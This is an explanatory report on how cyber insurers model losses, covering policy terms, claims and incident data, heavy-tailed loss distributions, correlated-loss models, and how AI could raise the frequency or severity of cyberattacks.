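# What Cyber Insurance Loss Modelling Teaches About the Risk of AI-Enabled Cyberattacks

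## Cyber insurance, loss modelling and AI: the background

Cyber insurance covers financial losses from an attack on a firm's computer systems, a theft of its data or, in many policies, an accidental software failure. AIG launched the first American product in 1996 or 1997, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *An Overview of the Global Cyber (Re)Insurance Market* (2025). That policy paid mainly for lawyers and settlements after thieves took customers' credit card details from a client's servers. Cover has widened a great deal since then. Insurers price it using loss modelling, which means estimating how often losses will happen, how large they will be and how many clients one event could hit together.

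AI developers, governments and insurers now all need estimates of how likely attacks that AI makes easier are, and how much they would cost. Developers want to know how much more harm criminals could do with a new model, governments have to decide which safeguards are worth their cost, and insurers must set next year's prices. Insurers have been pricing cyber losses the longest, so their methods are the natural place to start, but it is unclear how well those methods work when the attackers are changing.

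### What a policy pays for

VMIA, the public insurer of the Australian state of Victoria, issues its clients a *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2026) that contains the usual parts of a cyber policy. It covers the cost of restoring data and of responding to the incident: lawyers, specialists who find and contain the intrusion, letters to the people whose data leaked, a call centre and a year of credit monitoring. Under the extortion clause, the insurer reimburses a ransom only if the payment is legal and the insurer agreed to it in writing beforehand. The reimbursement is never more than the covered loss the client would have had without paying. Business interruption cover replaces the net profit the client would have earned, plus running costs such as payroll that continue while systems are down. The liability clauses deal with other people's claims against the client and regulators' fines.

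First-party losses, meaning the client's own losses, made up 62% of the claims that the reinsurer Munich Re was actively managing, according to its *Cyber insurance* (2026). Liability claims made up the rest.

Interruption can also start at a supplier. The London insurer Beazley covers this as "dependent business loss", and gives the example of ransomware that shuts down a client's cloud provider. Insurers often set a lower limit for these losses. In the policy described in the Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Cyber Liability Insurance Overview* (2025), the main layer pays up to $2 million for most losses but only up to $750,000 for interruption at a supplier. A lower limit makes sense for the insurer because one supplier's failure can bring claims from many clients.

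### Insured loss and economic loss

Economic loss is the total loss to everyone affected by an event. Insured loss is the part that insurers pay, and several contract terms limit that part.

A waiting period is the number of hours a client must be down before interruption cover starts. It is usually 12 hours, according to the broker Get Indemnity, so a six-hour outage at a cloud provider may cost insurers nothing, even if it stops many firms. Under the VMIA policy, cover for lost income ends 180 days after the interruption begins. A retention is the first part of a loss, which the client pays ($500,000 in Washington's case), and a limit is the most the insurer will pay. Exclusions remove whole causes or kinds of loss from cover. VMIA pays no interruption loss when a power or telecommunications network outside the client's control fails. It also excludes war (though not cyber terrorism), most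 physical damage, and business lost because customers go elsewhere afterwards.

Suppose a manufacturer loses $300,000 of income for each day it is shut down. An attack halts it for 40 days, so it loses $12 million of income, and it spends $2 million on response and data recovery. It loses another $3 million because some customers leave for good, and its suppliers lose $5 million because they have nobody to sell to. The total economic loss is $22 million. The manufacturer's policy has a 12-hour waiting period, excludes lost customers and has a limit of $10 million. The waiting period excludes half a day's income, or $150,000, which leaves $13.85 million of covered cost, of which the policy pays $10 million. If the suppliers have no cover of their own, insurers pay about 45% of the economic loss.

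The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover followed this pattern on a far larger scale. It stopped production for more than a month and left many smaller suppliers unable to sell to the company. Dyson (2026) reports that insurers have since designed products for such suppliers, and that the year's high-profile attacks did not raise insurance prices, partly because some victims had little or no cover.

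Even a claim does not prove that there was an insured loss. In 2024 American insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without paying and 9,941 with a payment, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Among excess policies, which pay only when a loss exceeds another policy's limit, unpaid claims outnumbered paid ones by more than 20 to 1. Coverage also varies by country. The American Academy of Actuaries notes that Canadian policies exclude ransom payments more often than American or British ones, and that Japanese policies seldom cover business interruption.

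Nobody knows what share of all cyber losses insurers bear. *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain, 2023) cites "guesstimates" of the yearly cost of cybercrime from about $1 trillion to $8 trillion, against global cyber insurance premiums of $12–14 billion at the time. The range is too wide to establish the true total, but even its lower end implies that most losses are uninsured. The figures for natural hazards are much firmer. Munich Re puts losses in 2025 at $224 billion, of which insurers covered 48%. A government therefore cannot use insurers' payments as a measure of what a cyberattack costs society.

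### The size of the market

The reinsurer Swiss Re expects firms to pay $16.4 billion in cyber premiums in 2026 and $17.1 billion in 2027 (*Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*). North America accounts for $10.7 billion of the 2026 figure and Europe for $3.4 billion. Such estimates can change. Munich Re expected about $16.3 billion for 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025), but its *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) later put that year's total at nearly $15 billion. On either figure, cyber accounts for less than 1% of the world's property and casualty premiums.

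Large firms are much more likely to have cyber insurance than small ones. Swiss Re estimates that 60–70% of large corporations have a policy, compared with 10–20% of small and medium-sized firms and 5–10% of the smallest. Large American firms buy coverage with an average limit of about $120 million. Over the past five years, about ten losses a year would have exceeded that limit.

The best public figures come from the United States. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) gives premiums of $9.46 billion for 2025. The loss ratio, which is claims costs divided by premiums, rose from 48.7% to 53%.

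### The basic measures

The table below shows ten simulated years for an invented insurer with 1,000 clients. "Separate events" each hit one client, while a "shared event" hits many through one cause.

| Year | Separate events | Cost of separate events ($m) | Cost of shared event ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 24 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
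| 5 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 22 | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| 9 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Sum | 200 | 80 | 70 | 150 |

Frequency is the number of loss events expected in a year. The insurer had 200 separate events in ten years, a frequency of 20 a year, and two shared events, a frequency of 0.2. Severity is the cost of one event. It averaged $0.4 million for separate events ($80 million across 200 events) and $35 million for shared ones. The footprint of an event is the share of firms it affects. If each client in a shared event also loses $0.4 million, the Year 8 event affected 150 clients, a footprint of 15%, and the Year 4 event affected 25, a footprint of 2.5%.

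The third column is attritional loss, the ordinary, separate losses that an insurer expects every year. The fourth is correlated loss, in which many firms suffer losses from one shared cause. Some insurers divide the separate losses further. *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a Cyber Industry Steering Group paper by two insurers, a broker and the modelling firm Moody's, uses "attritional" only for small, frequent and predictable losses and puts the rare large ones in another category.

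Average annual loss is the mean loss over all simulated years. Here it is $150 million divided by ten, or $15 million. Attritional losses account for $8 million of this and correlated losses for $7 million. An insurer that charged less than $15 million a year would lose money in the long run.

The other measures come from ranking the yearly totals from largest to smallest. One year in ten reached $68 million, so the annual probability of a loss at least that large is 10%. Its return period, the inverse of that probability, is ten years. Two years reached $18 million, which gives a probability of 20% and a return period of five years. Five reached $9 million, which gives 50% and two years. Plotting each amount against its probability gives the exceedance curve, which shows the annual chance that losses reach or exceed each amount.

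A return period expresses how likely a loss is in any one year, not when it will happen. The chance of at least one 1-in-10-year loss within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, no matter how recently the last one happened. Insurers often plan around the 1-in-200-year loss, which has a 0.5% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year. Ten rows of data are too few to estimate that loss, so insurers use a catastrophe model, software that simulates many possible years of events and adds up the losses in each. With 10,000 simulated years, the 1-in-200-year loss is the 50th largest total.

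According to the Cyber Industry Steering Group, losses with short return periods mostly threaten an insurer's earnings, while those with long return periods threaten its capital, the money it holds to pay claims that premiums will not cover.

### Why a shared cause is dangerous

Suppose the insurer in the table collects $20 million in premiums each year. Over the decade it takes in $200 million and pays out $150 million, a comfortable loss ratio of 75% before running costs. If claims had been an even $15 million a year, the insurer would have had $5 million left over each year. In Year 8, though, it owes $68 million and has collected only $20 million, so it must find the other $48 million at once. Savings from earlier years might cover the gap, but the same event could have happened in Year 1, before the insurer had any savings. Insurers have to hold capital for such a year, and Pain notes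 that this limits how much cyber risk they can take on.

Good results are weak evidence of safety here. The loss ratio is between 30% and 50% in eight of the ten years, and nothing in those years indicates the result in Year 8.

Taking on more clients makes only the attritional part of an insurer's losses more predictable. If each of 1,000 clients has an independent 2% chance of a loss, the insurer expects 20 losses a year. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4 losses, which is 22% of the average. With 4,000 clients, the insurer expects 80 losses and the standard deviation is 8.9, or 11% of the average. But an event with a 15% footprint hits 150 clients out of 1,000 and 600 out of 4,000, so it is just as bad relative to premiums.

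Property insurers face correlated losses too, but they can limit them by insuring property in different places. A hurricane that wrecks houses in Florida doesn't damage houses in Japan, so an insurer of both can use premiums from one to pay claims in the other. Computer systems that are far apart can still fail together if they run the same software or rent from the same cloud provider. Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, calls such shared technology a "monoculture" and gives the example of WannaCry, ransomware that spread across 150 countries in 2017 through a flaw in Windows and cost an estimated $8 billion. A product or provider so widely used that its failure harms many firms at once is called a single point of failure. Such failures can also happen without an attack, as when the security firm CrowdStrike released a faulty update in 2024. Insurers call the build-up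 of exposure to these shared causes of loss "accumulation".

Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, can still spread some of the risk. The NAIC reports that they try to vary the technologies and industries of the firms they cover, as well as the countries. Varying technologies is harder than varying countries, because a client may not know which providers its own suppliers depend on. Reinsurance payouts are also often capped. Under the most common form of cyber reinsurance, the quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of premiums and losses, and the American Academy of Actuaries finds that most such contracts stop paying at a loss ratio of 300–350%. The loss ratio in year 8 of the table is 340%, so a 300% cap would leave the insurer to cover part of the reinsurer's share in the year it most needed help.

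Clients can also share a limit on payouts. Washington State's main policy is part of a programme that covers more than 8,000 public bodies, with a combined limit of $75 million a year. Thirty-eight members with full claims of $2 million each would use it up. The Washington State Department of Enterprise Services bought a further $4 million of cover for the state alone, partly in case that happens.

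The market's small size makes all this worse. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* reports modelling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re in which a single malware event costs insurers as much as a full year of global cyber premiums, roughly $16 billion. The same loss would take between 3% and 4% of the about $450–500 billion that property insurers collect each year.

### AI uplift

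AI uplift is the change that access to AI causes in the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed or how much damage they do. In the table's terms, more attackers, more attempts per attacker or a higher success rate would raise frequency. More damage per attack would raise severity, and an attack that spreads further would have a larger footprint.

The effect on an insurer depends greatly on which of these factors changes. If AI doubles the frequency of separate events and nothing else changes, the average annual loss rises from $15 million to $23 million, and the worst year goes from $68 million to $76 million. If AI instead doubles the frequency of shared events, the average rises slightly less, to $22 million, but a year like Year 8 comes about once in five years rather than once in ten. An insurer can handle the first change by raising its prices, but it may need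 much more capital to handle the second, even though the average loss is slightly lower.

Insurers lean towards the first picture for now. Munich Re expects AI agents to affect the frequency of attacks more than their severity in the near term. Swiss Re says that AI mainly amplifies existing risks and that there have been few AI-related claims so far. Insurers are also watching for the second picture, more closely since Anthropic launched Claude Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities.

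Pressure for better numbers is growing. In November 2026, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) described response firms with no capacity left for new victims, and *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that businesses were notifying more incidents. But a rising count is a poor measure of uplift. By Hinton's figures, claims at US insurers rose 20% in 2025 while the number of policies rose 33%, so claims per policy fell by about a tenth. That fall does not rule out uplift, since many of the new policies may be small and defenders use AI too. Measuring uplift requires comparing what attackers did with what they would have done without AI, and claims data only cover what they did.

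## What claims, incident records and victim surveys show about loss size

Estimating how much AI adds to cyber losses requires knowing how large those losses already are. The evidence comes from insurance claims, commercial databases of publicly reported incidents, complaints to the police, and surveys of victims. Where these records give amounts, the typical loss is much smaller than the average, because a few very large losses pull the average up. Researchers disagree about how large those rare losses can get. Some conclude that the average cyber loss is infinite and others that it is finite, and the answer depends a good deal on whose losses are in the data.

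### Insurance claims

Insurers ask for evidence before they pay, so claims give fairly reliable amounts. The *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), from the cyber-risk company NetDiligence, covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. Organisations with annual revenue below $2 billion made 98% of them. An incident cost these smaller organisations $325,000 on average, and the larger ones $11.9 million. Of the claims with a known cost, 66 out of 8,936 from smaller organisations (0.7%) reached $5 million, compared with 56 out of 235 (24%) from larger ones. Large organisations made fewer than 3% of these claims but 46% of those that reached $5 million, so an average over all claims is hard to interpret without knowing how many large companies are in the sample.

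NetDiligence's averages for 2024 alone are lower, at $230,000 for smaller organisations and $4.9 million for larger ones. By contrast, Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), which draws on the insurer's own claims up to December 2025, shows that the average cost of an American claim stayed stable for small clients, rose considerably for mid-sized ones and rose most for large ones. Chubb attributes the rise partly to business interruption and to lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. In Europe, where such lawsuits are rare, claims cost less at every size of firm.

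Both reports may be right. NetDiligence has about 47 large-company claims a year, so one $200 million incident would raise that year's average by more than $4 million. Some 2024 claims may also have still been open.

Claims data leave out everyone without insurance, including most small firms. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, compare an insurance contract to a "clipping" function. Losses below the client's retention don't appear in the data, and losses above the policy limit are recorded at the limit, so under a policy with a $10 million limit, losses of $12 million and $900 million both appear as $10 million. Open claims may contain only an estimate or a placeholder.

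Insurers' payments can fall well short of what an incident costs, even for ordinary claims. In NetDiligence's data, insurers paid an average of $416,000 on manufacturers' ransomware claims, while the incidents cost an average of $811,000. Policy limits cap what insurers pay, and Chubb notes that these limits have fallen since 2021 while losses have grown. Payments alone would therefore understate the growth in losses.

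### Public incident databases

Advisen, an American data company, collects incidents from news reports, regulators, government sources and the breach notices that US states publish. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) used Advisen's records for 2008 to 2020 in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*. They started with 132,126 events at 49,495 organisations, more than 80% of them in the United States. After they removed events with no dollar loss or with missing details about the firm, 3,792 remained, less than 3% of the original total.

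An incident enters this database only if it becomes public, and it helps measure severity only if somebody publishes its cost. This favours cases that end in court or lead to a fine. The largest category, at 37% of the 3,792 losses, is unauthorised contact or disclosure, meaning the misuse of personal information. Cyber extortion accounts for only 3%, whereas ransomware alone accounts for about a quarter of NetDiligence's claims. The different periods covered may explain part of the gap, since ransomware grew quickly from 2019, but companies also have good reason to keep an extortion payment quiet.

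The largest amounts are doubtful too. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) examined the same database in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* and warned that losses of $1 billion or more are often round numbers. Some are court awards that are unlikely to be paid in full. These few records strongly influence any estimate of the tail.

### Police complaints

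In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) analysed 208,037 cybercrime complaints collected from July 2015 to April 2019 by the French Gendarmerie, which polices rural areas and the outskirts of cities. About 70% gave no amount for financial damage. Among the 60,985 that did, the median was €522, the mean €3,477 and the maximum €8.1 million.

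Commercial cyber insurers do not cover most of these losses. Fraud made up 87.5% of the complaints of €500 or more. The database does not record whether the victim was a person or a company, but a manual check of the largest complaints showed that most came from individuals. Paris, Lyon and Marseille are missing because another police force handles complaints there.

Most victims never file a complaint. Dacorogna and colleagues cite an estimate that the true number of ransomware attacks is about 250 times the number of complaints. The recorded amounts also contained typing errors. An officer who left out a decimal point could turn €500.00 into €50,000, so the researchers checked the 1,100 largest amounts by hand.

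Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach victims who told neither the police nor an insurer. Their main weakness is in measuring rare, very large losses, which is easier to explain after the mathematics has been introduced.

### How to fit a tail

The standard model for large losses is the Pareto distribution. It gives the probability that a loss X is larger than some amount x:

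P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

Here m is the smallest loss the model covers, and a is the tail index, which measures how fast the chance of larger losses falls. If a is 1.5, a loss ten times larger is about 32 times less likely. If a is 0.9, it is about 8 times less likely. The mean loss is am/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1, and infinite when a is 1 or less. Some papers report 1/a, or the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1, but all figures here are values of a.

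Small losses rarely follow this formula, so researchers choose a threshold and fit only the losses above it. To do this, the Hill estimator divides each of those losses by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm of each ratio, and averages the logarithms. The estimate of a is the inverse of that average. For example, if the threshold is $1 million and the losses above it are $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million, the logarithms are 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 3.00. They average 1.37, so the estimate of a is 0.73. If the largest loss had been $5 million, the estimate would have been 0.98.

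Another common method subtracts the threshold from each larger loss and fits a "generalised Pareto" distribution to these excesses. The theoretical reason is that, for a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to this shape, whatever the smaller losses look like. The generalised Pareto has the same kind of tail as the simple Pareto, so it also gives a value for a.

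The theory does not determine how high the threshold should be. Peters and colleagues explain that a high threshold leaves few losses and makes the estimate unstable, while a low one biases the estimate by including ordinary losses that do not follow the formula. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give a rough rule of using the largest 1–5% of losses, which is between 38 and 190 of the 3,792 Advisen losses.

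The mean loss is finite only if the tail index, a, is above 1. The Hill estimate of a has a standard error of about a/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 100 such losses and an estimate of 1.1, the standard error is 0.11 and the 95% range runs from 0.88 to 1.32, which is too wide to settle whether the mean is finite. Distinguishing 1.1 from 1 takes about 465 losses above the threshold, or more than 9,000 losses in total if the threshold marks the top 5%.

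### Is the average loss infinite?

Chen and Wang defend models with an infinite mean, even though the world's money is finite, on the ground that they often fit large losses better. In practice, an infinite mean implies that the average of the recorded losses never stabilises, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to push it up again. Capping the model at some maximum loss makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on the cap. Chen and Wang cite earlier studies that found tail indices of 0.6–0.7 for cyber losses, about the same as for nuclear accidents.

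The Advisen study agrees with those earlier results, and the Gendarmerie study does not.

| | Malavasi and colleagues | Dacorogna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public incidents, mostly at US organisations | French police complaints, mostly from individuals |
| Period | 2008–2020 | July 2015–April 2019 |
| Losses with usable amounts | 3,792 | 60,985 |
| Median loss | $10,000 to $2.6 million, depending on the category | €522 |
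| Method | Hill estimates at many thresholds, then generalised Pareto fits | One model for all losses, with a generalised Pareto tail |
| Threshold in the Pareto fit | None in 8 of 14 categories | €9,999 (the top 3.4%) |
| Tail index | Typically below 0.5 | 1.24 (95% range 1.21–1.26) |
| Mean | Infinite | Finite |

Both results depend heavily on the method. For the generalised Pareto fits, Malavasi and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which a statistical test did not reject the model. In most categories this meant using no threshold, so the phishing "tail" starts with a loss of $800. They had little choice, since the top 5% of the 179 phishing losses would have been only nine. But a fit like this mainly describes how widely ordinary losses vary and assumes that the largest ones follow the same pattern.

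In one extreme case, Peters and colleagues fitted the information sector's losses from the smallest recorded, $1, upward and got a tail index of 0.09. Taken literally, this would mean that one loss in twelve exceeds $1 trillion, but the largest of the sector's 668 losses was $5 billion. When they left out the largest, least reliable losses, the estimates still changed considerably depending on how many they left out.

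The choice of distribution gives another reason to doubt the infinite mean. When Malavasi and colleagues compared several distributions on the full data set, the lognormal fitted better than the generalised Pareto, although a formal test rejected both. For malicious data breaches alone, the test rejected the generalised Pareto but not the lognormal. A lognormal distribution can produce very large losses, but its mean is always finite. Some of their Pareto models also implied a finite mean, with an index above 1 for certain combinations of company and incident type.

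The French estimate is also less secure than its narrow range suggests. Dacorogna and colleagues obtained the range by refitting the model ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the data. The result was stable under their method, but other methods gave different results on the same complaints. The Hill estimator gave 1.04, with a 95% interval of 0.73–1.82, and a maximum-likelihood fit gave 1.02, with an interval of 0.97–1.08. Both intervals extend below 1, where the mean is infinite. Two methods with much higher thresholds gave 1.47 and 1.61, so the tail may become lighter further out. The preferred model also underestimated the loss that one complaint in 200 exceeds, putting it at 13 times the mean when it was 25 times the mean in the data.

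The different populations probably explain part of the conflict. A person can seldom lose much more than their savings and what they can borrow, while a company can lose months of revenue and then face lawsuits from millions of customers.

The way losses get into the data also affects how heavy the tail looks. Suppose the true tail index is 1.24, and a loss 1,000 times larger than another is ten times as likely to reach a public database. If that pattern holds at all sizes, the recorded losses will have an index of about 0.91, which implies an infinite mean even though the true mean is finite. The French data are biased in the other direction, because they contain few of the large companies whose losses would make the tail heavier.

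Differences between the populations cannot fully explain the spread in estimates, though, because estimates also vary widely within each data set. A fair comparison would apply the same method to both data sets, with thresholds that cut off the same share of losses.

Henderson and colleagues provide some separate evidence from claims. They counted victims instead of dollars to avoid the clipping problem, and used a language model to find more than 150 events in claims from 2020–2024 that each hit at least two organisations. The number of victims per event had a tail index of 0.74, although a lognormal distribution fitted about as well.

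The index for costs depends on how quickly costs rise with the number of victims. If an event with ten times as many victims costs ten times as much, the index for costs is also 0.74 and the mean cost is infinite. If it costs only five times as much, the index is 1.06 and the mean is finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per stolen record falls as breaches get larger, which would favour the second case, at least for data theft.

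For company losses, values from about 0.6 to somewhat above 1 are all plausible, and the data do not show whether the mean is finite. It would be a mistake to apply the French result to large companies.

### What a policy limit does to the tail

For an insurer, the question matters less than it seems to, because policies have limits. If the limit is L, the expected payment per loss under the Pareto formula is

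m + m/(a − 1) × [1 − (L/m)^(1−a)]

which is finite for any value of a other than 1 (where a slightly different formula applies and also gives a finite answer). The table uses m = $100,000 and leaves out the client's retention.

| Tail index | Mean loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $10m | Expected payment, $10m limit | Expected payment, $1bn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $300,000 | 0.1% | $280,000 | $298,000 |
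| 1.1 | $1.1 million | 0.6% | $469,000 | $702,000 |
| 0.9 | Infinite | 1.6% | $685,000 | $1.6 million |

With a $10 million limit, an insurer that assumes a tail index of 1.1 when the true value is 0.9 will underestimate its payments by about a third. That is a serious error, but the insurer can raise its prices once it notices. With a $1 billion limit, it would underestimate its payments by more than half and be much worse off.

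The limit does not reduce the loss itself, so the client and others bear whatever the insurer does not pay. At a tail index of 1.5, they bear only 7% of the average loss. At 1.1 they bear $631,000 out of $1.1 million, or 57%, and at 0.9 their expected share is infinite. Insurers can therefore run a profitable business without knowing much about the far tail, but a government needs to know about it because its exposure has no limit.

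According to Dacorogna and colleagues, reinsurers already offer only limited cover for other hazards when the tail index is 1 or less, as it can be for earthquakes, so that their own expected loss stays finite.

Cyber risk can be insurable even if the mean loss is infinite, because policy limits keep the insurer's expected payment finite. Insurers sell cover with such limits, so far at a profit. Malavasi and colleagues calculated that to insure a financial company worth $1 billion against malicious data breaches, with payments of up to 10% of its wealth per loss, an insurer would need more than e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the company's wealth. The figure is this large, even though no single payment can exceed $100 million, partly because of their assumptions about how much risk the client and the insurer will accept.

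A limit caps each client's claim, however, and not the number of claims that one event causes.

### The yearly cost of cybercrime

Estimates of what cybercrime costs the world each year run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from a research organisation that works on AI governance, reviewed 27 of them. It warns that security vendors have a commercial interest in high numbers and that other estimates use questionable methods. It then built its own from three sources:

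- A British government survey of businesses, scaled up to the world, gives about $200 billion a year in direct losses and response costs.
- An American academic survey of individuals, also scaled up, gives about $200 billion in direct losses.
- Global spending on cybersecurity gives about $100 billion for defence.

The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damage to reputation and harm to national security, because these are hard to measure. The top of the interval is about the same as the bottom of the range that Pain collected.

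GovAI prefers large victim surveys because they do not depend on people reporting crimes and need fewer assumptions than estimates from macroeconomic models. This is a sound choice for common losses, but surveys measure rare ones poorly when the distribution of losses has a heavy tail. In the Pareto example with an index of 1.1, losses above $10 million are only 0.6% of all losses but 63% of the total cost. A survey that finds 100 victims has a 53% chance of including none of these losses, in which case its estimate of the average will be much too low. If it happens to include a loss of $200 million, that loss alone adds $2 million to an average that should be $1.1 million.

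Extending British and American results to the rest of the world adds another uncertainty. GovAI had to do this using the size of each economy, and it calls for data from more countries.

Even so, the estimate is a more useful baseline than most because readers can see its parts and compare them with other figures. Commercial cyber insurance covers almost none of the $200 billion estimated for individuals. The $200 billion estimated for businesses is more than 13 times the cyber premiums for 2025.

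GovAI made the estimate to help AI companies judge how much additional damage would be serious. If the true total is $500 billion, a 20% increase due to AI would add $100 billion a year, enough to reach the damage thresholds that some companies have set. That could happen even if AI only made existing kinds of attack more efficient. But GovAI doubts that anyone could detect such an increase directly, because the data are so incomplete. The 90% interval for today's total is $900 billion wide, nine times the size of that increase.

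## Mathematical models of losses that strike many firms at once

A policy limit caps each claim, but an insurer can still fail if thousands of capped claims arrive in the same week. To estimate that risk, it needs a model of how losses at different firms depend on each other. Actuaries have four main ways to build one. Models with the same average loss can predict very different losses in the worst years, and claims from ordinary years are little evidence of which prediction is right.

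### The collective risk model

Insurers in every line of business start from the collective risk model, in which the total loss in a year is

S = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N

Here N is the random number of losses and each Y is the random size of one loss. In the standard version, the sizes are independent draws from one distribution and do not depend on the number of losses, so the average total loss is the average number of losses times the average size. Actuaries usually model N with a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they happen independently at a known average rate.

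Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, explain why cyber losses fit this model badly. Insurers have few claims records, and attack methods change so fast that last year's rate may be wrong this year. The number and size of losses can also be linked, because a firm with weak security tends to suffer both more breaches and worse ones. Above all, one incident can hit many of an insurer's clients, and the insurer can't use their locations to predict which ones, as it can for floods or earthquakes.

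They divide cyber risk into three types:

- Idiosyncratic risk affects one firm independently of the others, as when an employee makes a mistake.
- Systematic risk comes from something that firms share, such as the same software or cloud provider. An outside cause hits them together, but they do not infect each other.
- Systemic risk spreads from firm to firm, as a computer worm does. It also includes cases where one firm's decisions about security change the risk for others.

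The standard model handles idiosyncratic risk well, but modelling systematic risk requires a common factor, and modelling systemic risk requires some form of feedback. An event can belong to more than one type. WannaCry, for example, exploited a flaw that many firms shared and then spread by itself. Some researchers use "systemic" for shared weaknesses too.

### A common shock

The simplest way to add dependence is to split each firm's annual loss rate into two parts, as Zeller and Scherer (2024) do in *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?*:

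λᵢ = λᵢ,own + (sum of λₛ over the shared weaknesses s that firm i has)

The first part is the rate of losses that affect firm i alone. Each λₛ is the rate of events that exploit one shared weakness, such as a flaw in a popular email server. To estimate these rates, an insurer has to know which products its clients use and what caused each past claim.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms that each expect 0.01 losses a year, at $1 million per loss. The insurer expects 100 losses a year, at a total cost of $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is 10 losses, and the 1-in-200-year total is about $126 million.

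Now suppose that only 0.008 of each firm's rate of 0.01 comes from independent losses, and that a shock with a 1% annual chance hits 20% of the firms. The shock adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to each firm's rate, so the rate is still 0.01 and the mean total loss is still $100 million. But a year with a shock brings 2,000 losses on top of the usual 80. About half of these years, or 0.5% of all years, cost more than $2.08 billion, so that is now the 1-in-200-year loss, more than 16 times the figure for independent losses.

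The insurer would get little warning of a shock from its own claims. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and in those years it sees about 80 losses a year, from which it can estimate the independent rate and little else. Ten quiet years do not even put a tight limit on the chance of a shock. If that chance were 26% a year, a quiet decade would still happen about one time in twenty. Quiet years also contain no information about a shock's footprint. If a shock would hit 40% of firms, claims in quiet years would be the same, but the 1-in-200-year loss would be $4.08 billion.

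The choice of return period can also hide the problem. Suppose the shock has a 0.4% annual chance and hits half the firms. The mean is again $100 million, and the shock costs about $5.08 billion when it comes. But the 1-in-200-year loss falls to about $109 million, because the shock comes only once in 250 years on average.

An insurer may fail to recognise that several incidents came from the same event. Zeller and Scherer modelled ten firms that together have 55 incidents a year on average, most of them from shared events. With full information, the insurer estimates that the firms will exceed 113 incidents in only one year in 200. If claims staff trace each incident to its shared cause only half the time, that estimate drops to 90, and if they never do, it drops to 76. The average stays at 55 in all three cases, so prices for single clients look right even when the insurer underestimates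 the one-in-200-year figure by up to a third.

A shared cause is easy to spot when it is widely reported, as when attackers in early 2021 exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, at an estimated 60,000 organisations. Losses from the flaws in the Windows printing service that Microsoft disclosed later that year can be harder to trace because, as Zeller and Scherer point out, attackers could use such flaws to get in and do the damage much later, on a different system. A claims handler who only has to decide whether the policy covers the loss may never record how it began. Recording the cause of every claim would be a fairly cheap improvement, though it cannot help with shocks that have not happened yet.

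Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, apply a similar idea to cloud outages. In their ordinary regime, outages at different clients are independent. In their stressed regime, one provider fails for all its users at once, and for the same length of time. If a client's backup plan starts before the outage ends, its loss is

c × [U + b(T − U) + bV/2]

where c is the cost of one day without the cloud, T is the length of the outage in days, U is the time before the backup starts, b is the share of the loss that remains with the backup running, and V is the time the client needs to recover after the service returns. With a three-day outage, a backup that starts after one day and halves the loss, and a two-day recovery, the client loses 2.5 days' worth of costs. Without a backup it loses four. Differences in U and V average out over many clients, but T is the same for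 everyone, so a larger portfolio gives no protection against a long outage.

### Copulas

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution F can be written as

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

where F₁ to F_d are the distributions of each firm's loss and C is the copula. This lets an insurer estimate each firm's losses first and choose the dependence between them separately. Under a Gaussian copula, extreme losses at two firms become close to independent far enough into the tail (unless the firms are perfectly correlated). Under a t-copula or a Gumbel copula with positive dependence, they keep occurring together.

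Fitting a copula requires records of losses at many firms over the same periods, including enough bad periods to show how losses behave in the tail. Cyber insurers have few such records. Awiszus and colleagues also describe copulas as a top-down approach, which imposes a pattern of dependence without modelling what produces it. An insurer therefore cannot use a copula to work out what would change if half its clients moved to another cloud provider.

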